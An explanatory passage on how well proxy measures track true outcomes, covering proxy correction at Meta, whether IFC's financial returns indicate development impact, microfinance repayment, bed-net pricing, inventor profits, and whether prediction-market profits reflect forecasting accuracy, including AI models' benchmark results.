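That proxy had agreed closely with the experts on the accounts in the queue. After reweighting, it caught only 17% of scams, and two other candidates caught about 30%. Meta rejected all three. Darmon and colleagues recommend checking whether the sample is representative before checking or correcting the proxy, since every later step uses the same sample.

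Some proxies need no correction. Another Meta team wanted to know how its experiments affected revenue after unpaid bills, which takes more than 60 days to measure. A model's early predictions were poor for individual users, but across 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, the predicted effects accounted for 82% of the variation in the measured effects, and 23 of the 27 had the right sign. The predicted sizes were too inaccurate to replace the measured ones, so the team uses the predictions to decide whether to launch a change and waits for the real outcome when it needs an exact figure.

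Correcting a proxy that has no bias only adds noise. Darmon and colleagues prove that the original version of the correction reduces the expected squared error only if the proxy's bias is larger than:

standard deviation of (true outcome − proxy value) ÷ √n

With 50 true outcomes and a correlation of 0.8, this threshold is 0.089 standard deviations. The rule is hard to apply because the estimate of the bias from those 50 outcomes also has a standard error of 0.089, which is too large to tell reliably whether the bias is above the threshold. Correcting is safer unless earlier data show that the bias is small.

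The obstacles at Meta were often more mundane. Teams sometimes had not recorded the proxy in advance, or had stored it in a different system from the true outcome, so they had to work out which records belonged together. Some also chose a less accurate proxy because it worked with their existing software.

### Is one more true outcome worth its cost?

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to divide it between true outcomes and proxy values. Suppose a true outcome costs $100, a proxy value costs $1, and the budget is $10,000. The table shows the standard error of the best estimate under three plans:

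| Plan | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 true outcomes, no proxy | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 50 true outcomes, 5,000 proxy values | 0.086 | 0.135 |
| 89 true outcomes, 1,100 proxy values | 0.068 | 0.101 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the best ratio at these prices is about twelve proxy values for each true outcome. At 0.3, both plans that use the proxy do worse than spending the whole budget on true outcomes.

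Extra precision is worth paying for only if it could change a decision. Suppose an evaluator will continue a programme if its estimated net benefit is above zero. She already has 50 true outcomes and 5,000 proxy values with a correlation of 0.8, and no other information. A benefit of one standard deviation would be worth $1 million in total. The value of more data is the chance that it changes her decision, multiplied by the average gain when it does:

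| Estimated benefit so far | One more true outcome (cost $100) | 50 more (cost $5,000) | Knowing the exact benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $230 | $15,300 | $25,100 |
| 0.10 | $0 | $1,200 | $5,100 |
| 0.30 | $0 | $0 | $5 |

The standard error is 0.086 in all three rows, so precision alone doesn't show whether to keep measuring. When the estimate is close to zero, measuring even one more outcome is worth more than twice its cost. When the estimate is 0.10, one more outcome has almost no chance of changing the decision, and 50 more might change it but would cost more than they are worth. When the estimate is 0.30, the evaluator should stop measuring.

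These figures cover only one decision. Darmon and colleagues advise teams to keep the data and sampling systems they build for a first check, because they will need them again for new versions of the proxy. At an estimate of 0.10, another 50 true outcomes would be worth collecting if they were equally useful for five such decisions.

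## Does financial return show whether a development investment did good?

A small sample of true outcomes can correct a proxy, but even a small sample is hard to get in development finance. The accounts show the financial return, and a company can count its employees, but nobody sees how many of them would have found work anyway or how much a new power station helped the factories nearby.

*Development finance institutions* are investors, mostly owned by governments, that lend to private companies in poorer countries or buy shares in them. They aim to help those countries develop, but they usually also have to earn a return. One of the largest is the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector arm, which invested about $50 billion between 1991 and 2006. Its founding rules require it to invest where private capital is not available on reasonable terms.

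If financial return were a good proxy for development, development finance institutions could largely judge themselves as private investors do. Gavin Wilson, writing for IFC in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, argues that it is, because a fast-growing company hires more people, pays more tax and exports more, and so is likely to reward its investors and help the local economy.

### Why profit and benefit can part ways

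*Independent Evaluation of IFC's Development Results 2007* (Independent Evaluation Group, 2007) describes a mobile phone network in an Asian country where people had waited more than ten years for a landline. The network attracted nearly half a million subscribers, more than twice the expected number. It also paid taxes and licence fees, rented a railway company's cables, and pushed down prices by competing with other networks. The Group, which evaluates IFC's work and reports to the World Bank's board, gave the project the highest ratings for both commercial success and benefit to the economy.

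A firm that fails can't do any of this for long. In a 2009 report, the Independent Evaluation Group describes an industrial estate in the Middle East that met every environmental and social requirement while it was being built. The estate attracted only one short-term tenant, closed, and laid off nearly 150 people.

But profit only measures what the owners gain. Economists calculate an *economic return* by adding gains and losses to everyone else, such as customers, workers, neighbours and taxpayers. The table shows three invented projects that each cost $100 million, with yearly gains and losses in millions of dollars:

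| | Phone network | Cement plant protected by a tariff | Rural clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Taxes paid | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Gain or loss to customers | 9 | −13 | 11 |
| Extra income for workers | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pollution | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Total gain to the country | 26 | 2 | 14 |

The phone network and the cement plant are equally profitable, but the cement plant makes its profit by charging customers more than imported cement would cost without the tariff. A monopoly or a subsidy can have the same effect. The clinics barely make a profit because they charge patients so little, yet they do the country seven times as much good as the cement plant.

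An investor can't tell from the return which kind of project it has. Whether return is still a useful guide depends on how common each kind is among the projects development institutions finance.

### What the evaluators found

IFC's evaluators give each project in their sample two ratings. The investment rating covers IFC's own return. A loan passes if IFC expects full repayment with interest, and a shareholding passes if its return exceeds what a loan to the same company would have earned plus a premium for the extra risk. The development rating covers the project's effect on the country, on a six-point scale whose top three grades count as "high". Evaluators usually give both ratings about five years after IFC approves the project.

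The 2007 report covers 627 projects that the Group evaluated between 1996 and 2006. The 2009 report covers projects that reached maturity between 2006 and 2008. Wilson counts 176 of them, although the report itself lists 178 reviews. The first four rows below come from those reports, and the last two follow from them:

| | 1996–2006 | 2006–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| High return, high development | 46% | 66% |
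| High return, low development | 10% | 11% |
| Low return, high development | 13% | 5% |
| Low return, low development | 31% | 17% |
| Share of high-return projects with high development | 82% | 86% |
| Share of low-return projects with high development | 30% | 23% |

In the later period the two ratings agreed for 83% of projects, the figure Wilson cites. Someone who assumed that every project had a high development rating would have been right for 72% of them, so knowing the return improved accuracy by only 11 percentage points. In the earlier period, when high development ratings were less common, knowing the return raised accuracy from 59% to 77%.

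As yes-or-no measures, the two ratings have a correlation of about 0.53 in the earlier period and 0.58 in the later one. These happen to be close to the 0.60 in the invented fund.

The 23% figure for low-return projects in the later period is rough because it comes from only about 39 projects, about nine of which had a high development rating. Its 95% interval runs from 13% to 38%.

Both samples also contain only projects that IFC chose to finance. Wilson says that IFC aims for every investment to do well both financially and developmentally, so it presumably turns away many firms that look profitable but harmful, and many that look useful but unprofitable. Including such firms would lower the agreement between the ratings. The 83% therefore describes projects that passed IFC's checks, and the figure may well be lower for profitable firms in general.

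### Profit on both sides of the comparison

Evaluators arrive at the development rating by considering four parts:

- *Project business success*: for an ordinary company, whether the project earned at least its cost of capital.
- *Economic sustainability*: whether the economic return was at least 10%, where it can be measured.
- *Environmental and social effects*: whether the project met IFC's standards.
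- *Private sector development*: whether the project helped business more widely, for example by increasing competition or setting an example that others could follow.

The first part of the development rating is profit. Profit also affects the second part, because the economic return is calculated from the financial return, and the fourth, because evaluators ask whether the project created a lasting firm that can attract finance. So when IFC compares its own return with the development rating, it is partly comparing two measures of profit.

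This overlap alone could account for more than half of the agreement beyond chance, if we assume that the four parts are unrelated, vary equally and count equally, and that IFC's return follows business success exactly. The return would then have a correlation of 0.5 with the average of the four parts, even though it is unrelated to three of them. By the formula given earlier for two normal variables, return and development would fall on the same side of their averages 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The actual agreement in 1996–2006 was 77%.

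The calculation shows only that the overlap is large enough to matter, because the real parts are related and IFC's return doesn't follow business success exactly. In 1996–2006, 56% of projects gave IFC a high return but only 46% succeeded as businesses, so at least a tenth paid IFC well without earning their cost of capital.

A better test is to compare return with a part of the rating that doesn't include profit. The 2007 report found a robust link between IFC's return and business success, economic sustainability and private sector development. It found no such link with environmental and social effects, where projects typically did well even when IFC's return was low. Those effects are the part of the rating that depends least on profit, so the finding fits the suspicion that much of the agreement between return and the rating arises because both include profit. The finding doesn't prove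 this, because meeting environmental standards is only one kind of benefit, and profitable firms may still do more for customers and workers.

Profit can reasonably count as part of development. A firm that earns its profit by making something useful has created wealth, and the benefit to its owners counts too. Including profit is a problem only when someone cites the correlation between financial return and development as evidence that profitable firms also do good in other ways.

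### How much judgement goes into the rating?

Evaluators can weight the four parts differently for each project rather than simply averaging them, so pollution can count for more at a mine than at an insurance company. In *A Review of IEG's Methodology for Assigning Development Outcome Ratings*, the Group checked how much this freedom had affected 672 ratings. It scored each part from 0 (unsatisfactory) to 3 (excellent), averaged the four scores, and made a table of suitable overall ratings for each average. Only 14 ratings (2%) would have been different under the table, and only 7 would have moved between high and low.

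The ratings are less mechanical than this suggests. The evaluators were consistent, but the four parts didn't completely determine their overall ratings. The Group built the table from the same 672 ratings, and the table allows two overall ratings for each average score. For averages between 1.33 and 1.67, one of the two counts as high and the other as low.

Business success alone can still change the rating. Suppose a project scores 1, 2 and 2 on the other three parts. If it fails completely as a business, its average is 1.25 and the table gives it a low rating. If it is an excellent business, its average is 2 and the rating is high, even though its effects on the environment and on other businesses are the same.

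A "high" rating is also not very demanding. The lowest grade that counts as high is "mostly successful", which the guidance describes as one that IFC should be able to defend in public "without embarrassment". *Questioning the IFC's impact "without embarrassment"* (Bretton Woods Project, 2007) takes its title from that phrase. In 2006–2008, 22% of all projects were rated "mostly successful", almost a third of those rated high. The ratings don't measure the size of a benefit, so a factory that helps a hundred families can get the same grade as a power station that supplies a city.

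Finally, the same people see both the financial and the development results, so knowing that a project made money may lead them to judge its other effects more kindly. IFC's investment staff rate each project first, and the Independent Evaluation Group then checks their work. According to a later report by the Group, it draws a random 40% of eligible projects, which prevents staff from submitting only their successes but doesn't prevent this bias.

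### What returns on shares add

The return on a loan is a poor measure of how well a company is doing, because the lender receives the agreed interest whether the company thrives or barely survives, and often holds collateral in case the company fails. In 2006–2008, 92% of IFC's loans had satisfactory returns. If 72% of loan-financed projects had high development ratings, the same share as for projects overall, then knowing that a loan had a satisfactory return could raise the chance that its project was rated highly to at most 78% (0.72 ÷ 0.92).

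Shareholders gain when a company grows and lose when it shrinks, so the return on shares should be more informative than the return on loans. Wilson reports that the two ratings agreed for 89% of IFC's 64 equity investments, compared with 83% of all investments. In the 2007 report, about nine-tenths of the projects with high returns but weak development results involved loans, while about four-fifths of those with low returns but strong development results involved shares. A company can do a great deal of good without earning enough to compensate shareholders for their risk.

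IFC's overall profit on shares doesn't show how most of its investments did, because a few big successes account for most of that profit. Suppose an institution buys ten stakes for $10 million each. Nine lose half their value and one rises to $120 million. The portfolio is now worth $165 million, a gain of 65%. The institution could truthfully report an excellent return, even though nine of the ten companies would probably have poor development ratings.

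IFC's real record partly fits this pattern. In 1996–2006, 31% of its equity investments passed the test for a satisfactory return, compared with 74% of its loans, yet equity earned more overall. At the time of the 2007 report, its paper gains were about four times the gains it had collected by selling. The evaluators warned that continued profits depended on investors staying optimistic about emerging markets.

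Timing also affects both ratings. In 2006–2008, 58% of equity investments passed. Good business conditions in many countries helped both IFC's returns and its development results, though the evaluators also credit IFC with choosing and structuring its projects better. In the 27 past crises they examined, fewer than half of the projects under construction at the time achieved a high development rating. Part of the correlation between return and development may therefore come from the surrounding economy.

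IFC's figures give only a project-level correlation between financial return and development outcomes, so they don't show whether a manager who raises a project's return also improves its development outcome. A factory may become more profitable and hire more people because it is better run, but it can also become more profitable by raising its prices or cutting its staff.

CDC, the British government's development investor, made large profits after a reorganisation in 2004. In 2009 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee acknowledged this financial success but complained that there was little evidence of CDC's effect on poverty. CDC, now called British International Investment, still has to earn a return across its portfolio, but its strategy for 2022 to 2026 also has it score investments for their expected effect on development. These scores are forecasts, so they too are proxies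 that need checking against results.

### Would someone else have paid?

Even a perfect measure of a project's benefits doesn't show the institution's *additionality*, which is the difference its investment made compared with what would have happened without it. The development rating compares the country with and without the project. But IFC usually provides only about a quarter of a project's cost, and if another investor would have supplied that quarter, the country would have had the project anyway.

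Additionality can reverse the relation between return and benefit, because private investors also look for high returns. The table uses the invented fund's regression line to predict jobs from return, and adds made-up chances that someone else would have financed the same project:

| Expected return | Jobs created | Chance that others would have paid | Additional jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 32 | 10% | 29 |
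| 5% | 41 | 20% | 33 |
| 8% | 50 | 45% | 28 |
| 11% | 59 | 70% | 18 |
| 14% | 68 | 90% | 7 |

The number of jobs rises steadily with return, but the number of additional jobs falls once the return exceeds 5%. A fund that always backed the most profitable project would report 68 jobs but be responsible for about 7 of them. It would create more additional jobs by backing projects that are good enough to survive but not attractive enough for a commercial bank.

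The argument applies to the return investors expected beforehand. If everyone else expected a phone network in a poor country to lose money, and it made a large profit, the institution that funded it can claim both a high return and most of the credit. An institution's realised returns mix such cases with safe investments that private lenders would have been willing to make, and the two can look identical in the accounts.

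An investment can also be partly additional. The institution might get a project built two years earlier, make it larger, or persuade the company to treat its waste water. If it displaces a private investor, the country may still gain something, because that investor's money could go to another useful project.

The evaluators examined additionality for the first time in 2008, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Evaluation asks what value the IFC adds* (2008). They give IFC's "role and contribution" the top rating only if the project could not have gone ahead without IFC and IFC did much to make it succeed. In 2006–2008, 38% of projects in East Asia and the Pacific and 29% in sub-Saharan Africa had low additionality. In several of the East Asian cases, IFC's money itself added little. In Africa, the main difficulty was that clients were not committed to the changes IFC wanted.

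The 2009 report also compares development results by IFC's role and by the risk that the *sponsor*, the company or person behind the project, would perform badly:

| Share of projects with high development | IFC's role rated low | IFC's role rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk sponsor | 33% | 91% |
| High-risk sponsor | 0% | 78% |

The 2007 report similarly found very weak development results in middle-income countries where IFC's additionality was unclear. So in IFC's data, additional projects did better, and there is no sign that successful projects were less likely to be additional.

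These findings don't rule out the reversal in the invented table. The evaluators count advice and supervision as part of additionality, and these can make a project more successful, whereas the table covers only money. They also rate IFC's role after seeing how the project turned out, and the 2009 report acknowledges that a project's results sometimes influence how they judge IFC's work. Most importantly, the development rating gives a project full credit even if it would have gone ahead without IFC. Finding out whether high returns go with low additionality would require knowing which projects other investors were willing to finance at the time.

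### Studies that found little or no link

*Combining Good Business and Good Development* (Desai, Kharas and Amin, 2017) tested the related claim that companies with better environmental and social practices earn more. It used IFC's records of more than 1,000 projects in nearly 100 countries between 2005 and 2014. In a plain regression, a company with the worst environmental and social rating had a 45% chance of earning more than its cost of capital in a given year, and one with the best rating had a 57% chance. All the variables in the regression, including the rating, together explained only about 5% of the variation in whether companies were profitable.

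Such a comparison doesn't show what causes what. Good practices may raise profits, profitable companies may be able to afford good practices, or good managers may produce both. Desai and his colleagues therefore used *instrumental variables*, which are outside influences that change the rating but should have no other effect on profit. Their two instruments were whether the country had a seat on the UN Security Council that year and the country's score on an index of environmental performance. With these instruments, the link between practices and profit disappeared.

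This result is too imprecise to show that the effect "disappeared." The estimated effect of going from the worst rating to the best changed from a gain of 12 percentage points in the chance of being profitable to a loss of 48 points, but the standard error rose to 86 points. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 216 points to a gain of 121. A probability can't change by more than 100 points, so the interval includes every possible effect. The instruments were too weak to produce a useful estimate. Together with the control variables, they explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings.

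The instruments may not be valid either. The study itself cites evidence that countries on the Security Council receive more American aid and face fewer conditions on loans from the International Monetary Fund. Either could raise company profits without any change in environmental practice. Strict environmental policy can also impose costs on companies directly. In addition, the average company had less than three years of data, which is a short time for better practices to pay off. (One of the three researchers worked for IFC.)

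Even a precise finding of no causal effect wouldn't have ruled out profit as a proxy. If good managers tend to make companies both profitable and responsible, an investor can use profit to guess which companies are responsible, even though neither trait causes the other. The small difference in the plain regression is more relevant, and it suggests that profit would be a weak guide to environmental and social practice. Wilson mentions preliminary internal analyses in which IFC's more responsible companies earned "dramatically better" returns, but he gives no figures.

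In *Measuring the Development Impact of the IFC and Development Finance*, Kenny and Yang compared IFC investment with later results in infrastructure and finance. More IFC investment was followed by more private investment from other sources, but they had difficulty finding any effect on outcomes in those sectors. The first result could mean that IFC attracts other investors, or that it invests where they were about to invest anyway.

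The second result is a reason not to add up project ratings and assume that a country's services improved by the same amount, but it is weak evidence that the projects failed. According to the 2007 report, projects with IFC support made up only about 4% of private capital flows to developing countries, including the money from IFC's partners, so their effect could easily be hard to detect among everything else that changes a country's power supply or banking system. Kenny and Yang also studied the amount invested rather than the return, so their results can't show whether the more profitable investments did more good.

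### A portfolio, a single project and a new market

A manager with 100 projects can use returns to make a rough forecast of development ratings. If 80 have high returns and the 1996–2006 rates still apply, about 72 should have high development ratings. If only 50 have high returns, the forecast is about 56.

The manager can also make the forecast less accurate without meaning to. Suppose 50 of the portfolio's 100 investments are in shares, and the institution switches them to loans. At IFC's 1996–2006 rates, the number of high returns among those 50 would rise from about 16 to 37. The forecast would rise by 11 development successes, even if the companies were the same. Moving money to safer countries could raise both returns and development ratings while reducing the number of projects that needed the institution's money. A manager who reports returns to a government therefore has to show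 the mix of loans, shares and countries alongside them, and report additionality separately.

For someone judging one project, a high return is encouraging but leaves a lot of room for error. Between 14% and 18% of IFC's high-return projects had low development ratings, and between 23% and 30% of its low-return projects had high ones. Since the rating partly consists of profit, a return is probably an even weaker guide to the other effects. Finding out where the profit came from is more useful. If customers had no alternative, or a tariff kept competitors out, the company may resemble the cement plant. The investor's approval files may also show whether commercial banks had offered to lend on similar terms.

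An investor entering a new market has the hardest task, because success may be much rarer there. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2023* (2023) gives low success rates for IFC's projects in Africa, in countries affected by conflict or fragile government, and in countries poor enough to qualify for the World Bank's cheapest loans. The last two columns below show what a return would then indicate if it worked as well as it did in 1996–2006, when 78% of development successes and 24% of failures had high returns:

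| Projects | Share with high development | If the return is high | If the return is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IFC projects, 1996–2006 | 59% | 82% | 30% |
| Poorest countries, 2020–2022 | 36% | 64% | 14% |
| Africa, 2020–2022 | 27% | 54% | 10% |
| Fragile and conflict-affected countries, 2020–2022 | 11% | 28% | 3% |

In a fragile country, a project with a high return would still be more likely to have failed at development than succeeded. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that returns track development results there as well as they do elsewhere. Companies in fragile countries may be more likely to profit from a government licence or a lack of competitors. If half of the development failures there had high returns, instead of 24%, a project with a high return would have only a 16% chance of having succeeded. An investor can find out which share is closer to the truth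 by checking customers' prices, wages and pollution at its first few projects there, before it uses their returns to choose the next ones.

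## How well does money measure success in other fields?

A development investor's return leaves out most of the investment's effects on customers, workers and neighbours. Evaluators in other fields measure success with other sums of money, such as a borrower's repayments, the price a patient pays, an inventor's profit or a forecaster's winnings, and these fail as measures in different ways.

### Loans that nearly everyone repays

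Microfinance lenders make small loans to poor people, often without collateral. They have long cited their very high repayment rates as a sign that borrowers used the money well, since someone who earned nothing from a loan would struggle to repay it with interest.

People can repay a loan that did them no good. Suppose three women each borrow $200 and owe $240 a year later. One invests in a sewing machine and takes in $400. Another buys stock for a stall and takes in $240. The third takes in only $100 and sells a goat to raise the other $140. All three repay, so the lender records three successful loans, but the loan leaves the first woman $160 better off, the second no better off and the third $140 worse off.

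When nearly all borrowers repay, repayment is also a weak guide to which of them benefited. Suppose 98% repay and half of all borrowers benefit. Even if no defaulter benefited, the correlation between repaying and benefiting would be only 0.14, and 51% of those who repaid would have benefited, compared with 50% of all borrowers.

People who never borrowed have no repayment record, so the repayment rate can't show what difference a loan made. That requires a comparison with similar people who had less access to credit. Banerjee, Karlan and Zinman's *Six Randomized Evaluations of Microcredit* summarises six randomised trials that made this kind of comparison, run by different teams in six countries and published together in 2015. The effects were modestly positive but not transformative. The trials found some evidence that loans increase business activity, give people more choice over their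 work and spending, and give women more say in decisions, but no evidence that they reduce poverty or significantly raise living standards.

The trials measured the effect of access to loans, which is smaller than the effect of borrowing. If a quarter of households borrow and each of those gains $100, the average gain across all households is only $25, which a survey can easily miss. The average can also hide large differences between borrowers. Six years after lenders entered some neighbourhoods of Hyderabad, in India, Banerjee, Breza, Duflo and Kinnan found that households that already had a business before the lenders arrived had about twice the revenue of similar households in neighbourhoods the lenders had not entered. Other households had gained almost nothing. To find out which customers it helps, a lender would do better to ask who had a business beforehand than to look at who repaid.

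### Who buys a bed net?

Economists often treat the price someone will pay for a product as a sign of how much they value it. Some people therefore argue that aid programmes should charge for health products, because a small price will discourage those who don't need them or wouldn't use them. Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, tested this argument in Kenya with insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect against malaria.

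Cohen and Dupas randomised the price at which prenatal clinics sold mosquito nets to pregnant women. Some clinics gave them away, and others charged up to about a tenth of the full cost. To measure need, the researchers tested the women's blood for anaemia, which malaria often causes. They also visited some of the women at home in the following months to see whether they still had the nets and were using them.

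Women who paid higher prices for mosquito nets were no more anaemic than other clients of prenatal clinics, and women who got a free net were no less likely to use it than women who had paid. But in the 2008 version of their paper, Cohen and Dupas estimated that 75% fewer women would take a net at $0.75, the usual price for pregnant women in Kenya at the time, than if it were free.

That price covered only an eighth of the cost, so a net cost about $6. For every 100 women who would take a free net, the two policies compare as follows:

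| | Free | $0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Women who get a net | 100 | 25 |
| Cost to the programme | $600 | $131 |
| Cost per net | $6.00 | $5.25 |

Charging saves 75 cents a net but leaves 75 women without one. Free nets are better value if each does at least 14% more good than a net someone paid for, assuming the programme has no other costs. This is plausible because widespread use of nets also protects neighbours. Cohen and Dupas concluded that free distribution could save many more lives, probably at a lower cost per life.

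Willingness to pay failed as a proxy for need because it also depends on how much cash a person has. A woman at high risk of malaria may be unable to spare 75 cents that a woman at low risk could easily afford. The amount a woman will pay also reflects only the benefit to her own family, not to her neighbours.

Anaemia is a noisy measure of malaria because it has other causes, such as a lack of iron, so using it could hide a modest tendency for needier women to pay more. Need also varied little among the women, since nearly all pregnant women in a region with malaria need a net. A price might sort people better for a product that only a few of them need.

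### What inventors keep

An inventor's profit can leave out most of an invention's value even when every customer can afford the invention, because rivals copy the idea and competition lowers the price. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), Nordhaus estimated that producers captured only a "minuscule fraction" of the benefits of technological advances in the United States between 1948 and 2001. A Cafe Hayek blog post about the study, *What a Bargain!* (2004), gives the figure as 2.2%.

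A low share is not in itself a problem. If every inventor kept exactly 2.2%, an evaluator could multiply profit by 45 to find the value to society, and could rank inventions by profit without making a single mistake. Profit misleads only if the share varies, as it does among these invented examples (in millions of dollars):

| Invention | Value to society | Share kept | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
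| Patented kitchen gadget | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Factory process that rivals copy | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
| Surgical technique, published for free | 1,000 | 0% | 0 |

The gadget earns the most and is worth the least. More generally, profit is value multiplied by the share kept. If the two are unrelated and we measure all three on a logarithmic scale, the correlation between profit and value is:

1 ÷ √(1 + k²)

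Here k is the spread of the shares divided by the spread of the values. The correlation is 0.89 if the shares vary half as much as the values, and 0.45 if they vary twice as much. Nordhaus's estimate is an average for the whole economy outside farming, so an evaluator can't tell from it which of these is closer to the truth.

Evaluators can use investors' expectations of profits instead of waiting for the profits themselves. *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2012) valued patents by how the stock market reacted to news about them. For example, if a company worth $1 billion rises by 0.5% more than the market when it receives a patent, investors have added $5 million to its value. If they had thought the patent 60% likely, the share price already included 60% of its value, so the $5 million is the remaining 40% and the whole patent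 is worth $12.5 million.

Kogan and colleagues applied their measure to patents issued to American companies between 1926 and 2010. Patents that investors valued more highly tended to receive more citations from later work, a common measure of scientific importance. Companies' growth was also more strongly related to the stock-market values than to patent counts weighted by citations.

So a patent's value to shareholders carries some information about its scientific value, but that doesn't establish its value to society. A positive relation across thousands of patents can be too weak to judge any one of them by, and citations are only a proxy for usefulness. Shareholders can also gain at a rival's expense. Kogan and colleagues found that their measure is associated with substantial "creative destruction", in which new products displace old ones. If a patent worth $12.5 million to its owner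 takes $10 million of profit from a competitor, the two companies together gain only $2.5 million. Customers may gain much more, but the owner's share price doesn't include their gain or the competitor's loss.

### Scoring a forecast without money

Forecasting allows a better test of money as a proxy, because evaluators can measure accuracy directly once the outcomes are known. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

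Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, give the example of an event with a true chance of 60%. Alice forecasts 60% and Bob forecasts 100%. Both expect the event to happen, so if we count only right and wrong answers, they are equally accurate. The expected Brier score separates them:

expected score = true chance × (1 − true chance) + (forecast − true chance)²

Alice's expected score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.24 + 0.16, or 0.40. The 0.24 is the same for everyone because it measures how unpredictable the event is.

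That term also makes raw scores hard to compare. Someone who gives a 2% chance to events that happen 2% of the time will score about 0.02, which is excellent but requires no insight into any particular event. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares AI models' scores with a baseline. For questions that people bet on, the natural baseline is the market price. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that a forecaster can realistically beat a well-calibrated market by only 0.01 to 0.03. Someone who knows that the chance is 60% when the price implies 50% would have an advantage of 0.01.

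### Price, stake and luck

On a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Before fees, the expected profit on each contract bought is the event's true chance minus the price. A trader's forecast affects their total expected profit only by determining which contracts they buy and how many.

In a prediction market, an inaccurate forecaster can make money, while a perfectly accurate one earns nothing if the price already matches the forecast. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who says 90% when the price is 50 cents and the true chance is 60%. The forecast is off by 30 points and the market by only 10, but the forecaster still earns an expected 10 cents on each contract because the forecast and the true chance are both above the price.

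Their main theorem shows how accuracy and profit are related. For a yes-or-no question, suppose the forecaster buys contracts in proportion to her disagreement with the market, at a rate of 2 × (forecast − price). Ignoring trading costs:

expected profit = improvement on the market's Brier score + (forecast − price)²

In the example, the forecaster's score is 0.08 worse than the market's, the second term is 0.16, and the profit is 0.08. The second term is never negative, so anyone who beats the market's score and bets this way should make money, but a profit doesn't show that the forecaster's score was better than the market's.

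A forecaster who is more accurate than the market can still lose money, depending on how much she stakes on each bet. Suppose ten contracts each cost 50 cents. For nine of the events, the true chance is 48% and she says 52%. For the tenth, she correctly says 65%. Her average Brier score is better than the market's because of the tenth question. If she spreads $33 equally over the ten bets, she would lose about 20 cents on average. If she instead stakes in proportion to the gap between her forecast and the price, with $2 on each of the nine and $15 on the tenth, she would gain $3.78 on average. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) found, in a small and preliminary test, that changing how an AI system selected and sized its bets improved its results, although its forecasts stayed the same.

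Luck takes a long time to average out. Suppose a forecaster knows that the chance is 55% when the price is 50%, and bets $1 each time. She gains $1 with a probability of 55% and loses $1 otherwise, so her average profit is 10 cents with a standard deviation of 99.5 cents. For her expected profit to be 1.96 standard errors above zero, the number of bets has to be:

(1.96 × 0.995 ÷ 0.10)² ≈ 380

Even after 380 bets, she has only about a 50% chance of a statistically significant result. She needs nearly 780 bets for an 80% chance. After 100 bets, she would still be behind 13% of the time, while someone who guessed at random would be ahead 46% of the time. If fees and the gap between buying and selling prices add 2 cents to the cost of each contract, she needs about 1,060 bets instead of 380 for the same 50% chance.

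Comparing her Brier score with the market's would take even longer, about 1,520 questions. If she forecasts 55% when the market price is 50%, she can expect to make money if the true chance is above 50%, but to beat the market's score only if it is above 52.5%. A true chance of 55% is 5 points above the first threshold but only 2.5 points above the second, so comparing scores takes four times as many questions. Profit can therefore show sooner whether a forecaster knows something the market doesn't, if she bets the same way each time and costs are low.

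Profits are noisier when bets are on unlikely events. As *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains, a contract bought at 8 cents that pays $1 doesn't show that the price was wrong, because 8 in 100 such contracts should pay if the price is right. Someone who bought these contracts when the true chance was 10% would earn 25% on average, but would need more than 860 bets to show it.

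Errors in the data can create profits too. *Not feeling the buzz* (2023), a study of sports betting, warns that simulated returns are very sensitive to unusual odds, some of which are recording mistakes. A method can also appear to make money by picking out bookmakers whose odds are more generous than average, without predicting winners any better. The study cites a 2020 paper by Wunderlich and Memmert, which showed that betting returns are not a valid measure of a forecasting model's accuracy.

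### AI forecasters with published returns

Yang and colleagues tested both measures on AI models, using 1,367 events settled before 11 October 2025, about three-quarters of them in sports. They simulated a $1 bet on every market, choosing the side that looked like better value given the model's forecast.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Rank | Money back per $1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 1 | $0.943 | 1 |
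| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 2 | $0.864 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 3 | $0.909 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 4 | $0.883 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 5 | $0.805 | 5 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | | $0.899 | |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.70, but with only five models, unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 12% of the time. All five models lost money. GPT-5 lost nearly 6 cents per dollar even though its Brier score was slightly better than the market's, a difference well within the margin of error.

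Gu and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026, with about 94,000 forecasts from 18 forecasters, some of which were the same model with different instructions. When they set each stake in proportion to how far the forecast differed from the market's, forecasters' returns had a rank correlation of about 0.82 with their accuracy relative to the market. The five forecasters that were more accurate than the market also had the five highest returns, from 26% to 39%.

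The ranking was much less reliable for the other 13, where the correlation was about 0.5. Five of them made money in the simulation despite being less accurate than the market. The least accurate of all 18, a version of Qwen 3.5, returned 5.6%, with an interval from −2.1% to 13.3%. The researchers calculated that it lost 58 points because its forecasts were worse than the market's and gained 64 from the size of its disagreements with the market. Some of the agreement between the rankings is also built in, because the return under this rule includes the accuracy gap. The IFC's comparison of its returns with a development rating had the same weakness, because the rating included profit.

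The same forecasts gave very different returns when the researchers changed the stakes:

| Stakes | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the disagreement | +39% | +29% | +27% |
| Equal on every market | +9% | +2% | +4% |
| Only the largest disagreement in each event | +9% | −19% | −13% |
| Kelly formula | −100% | −100% | +1,247% |

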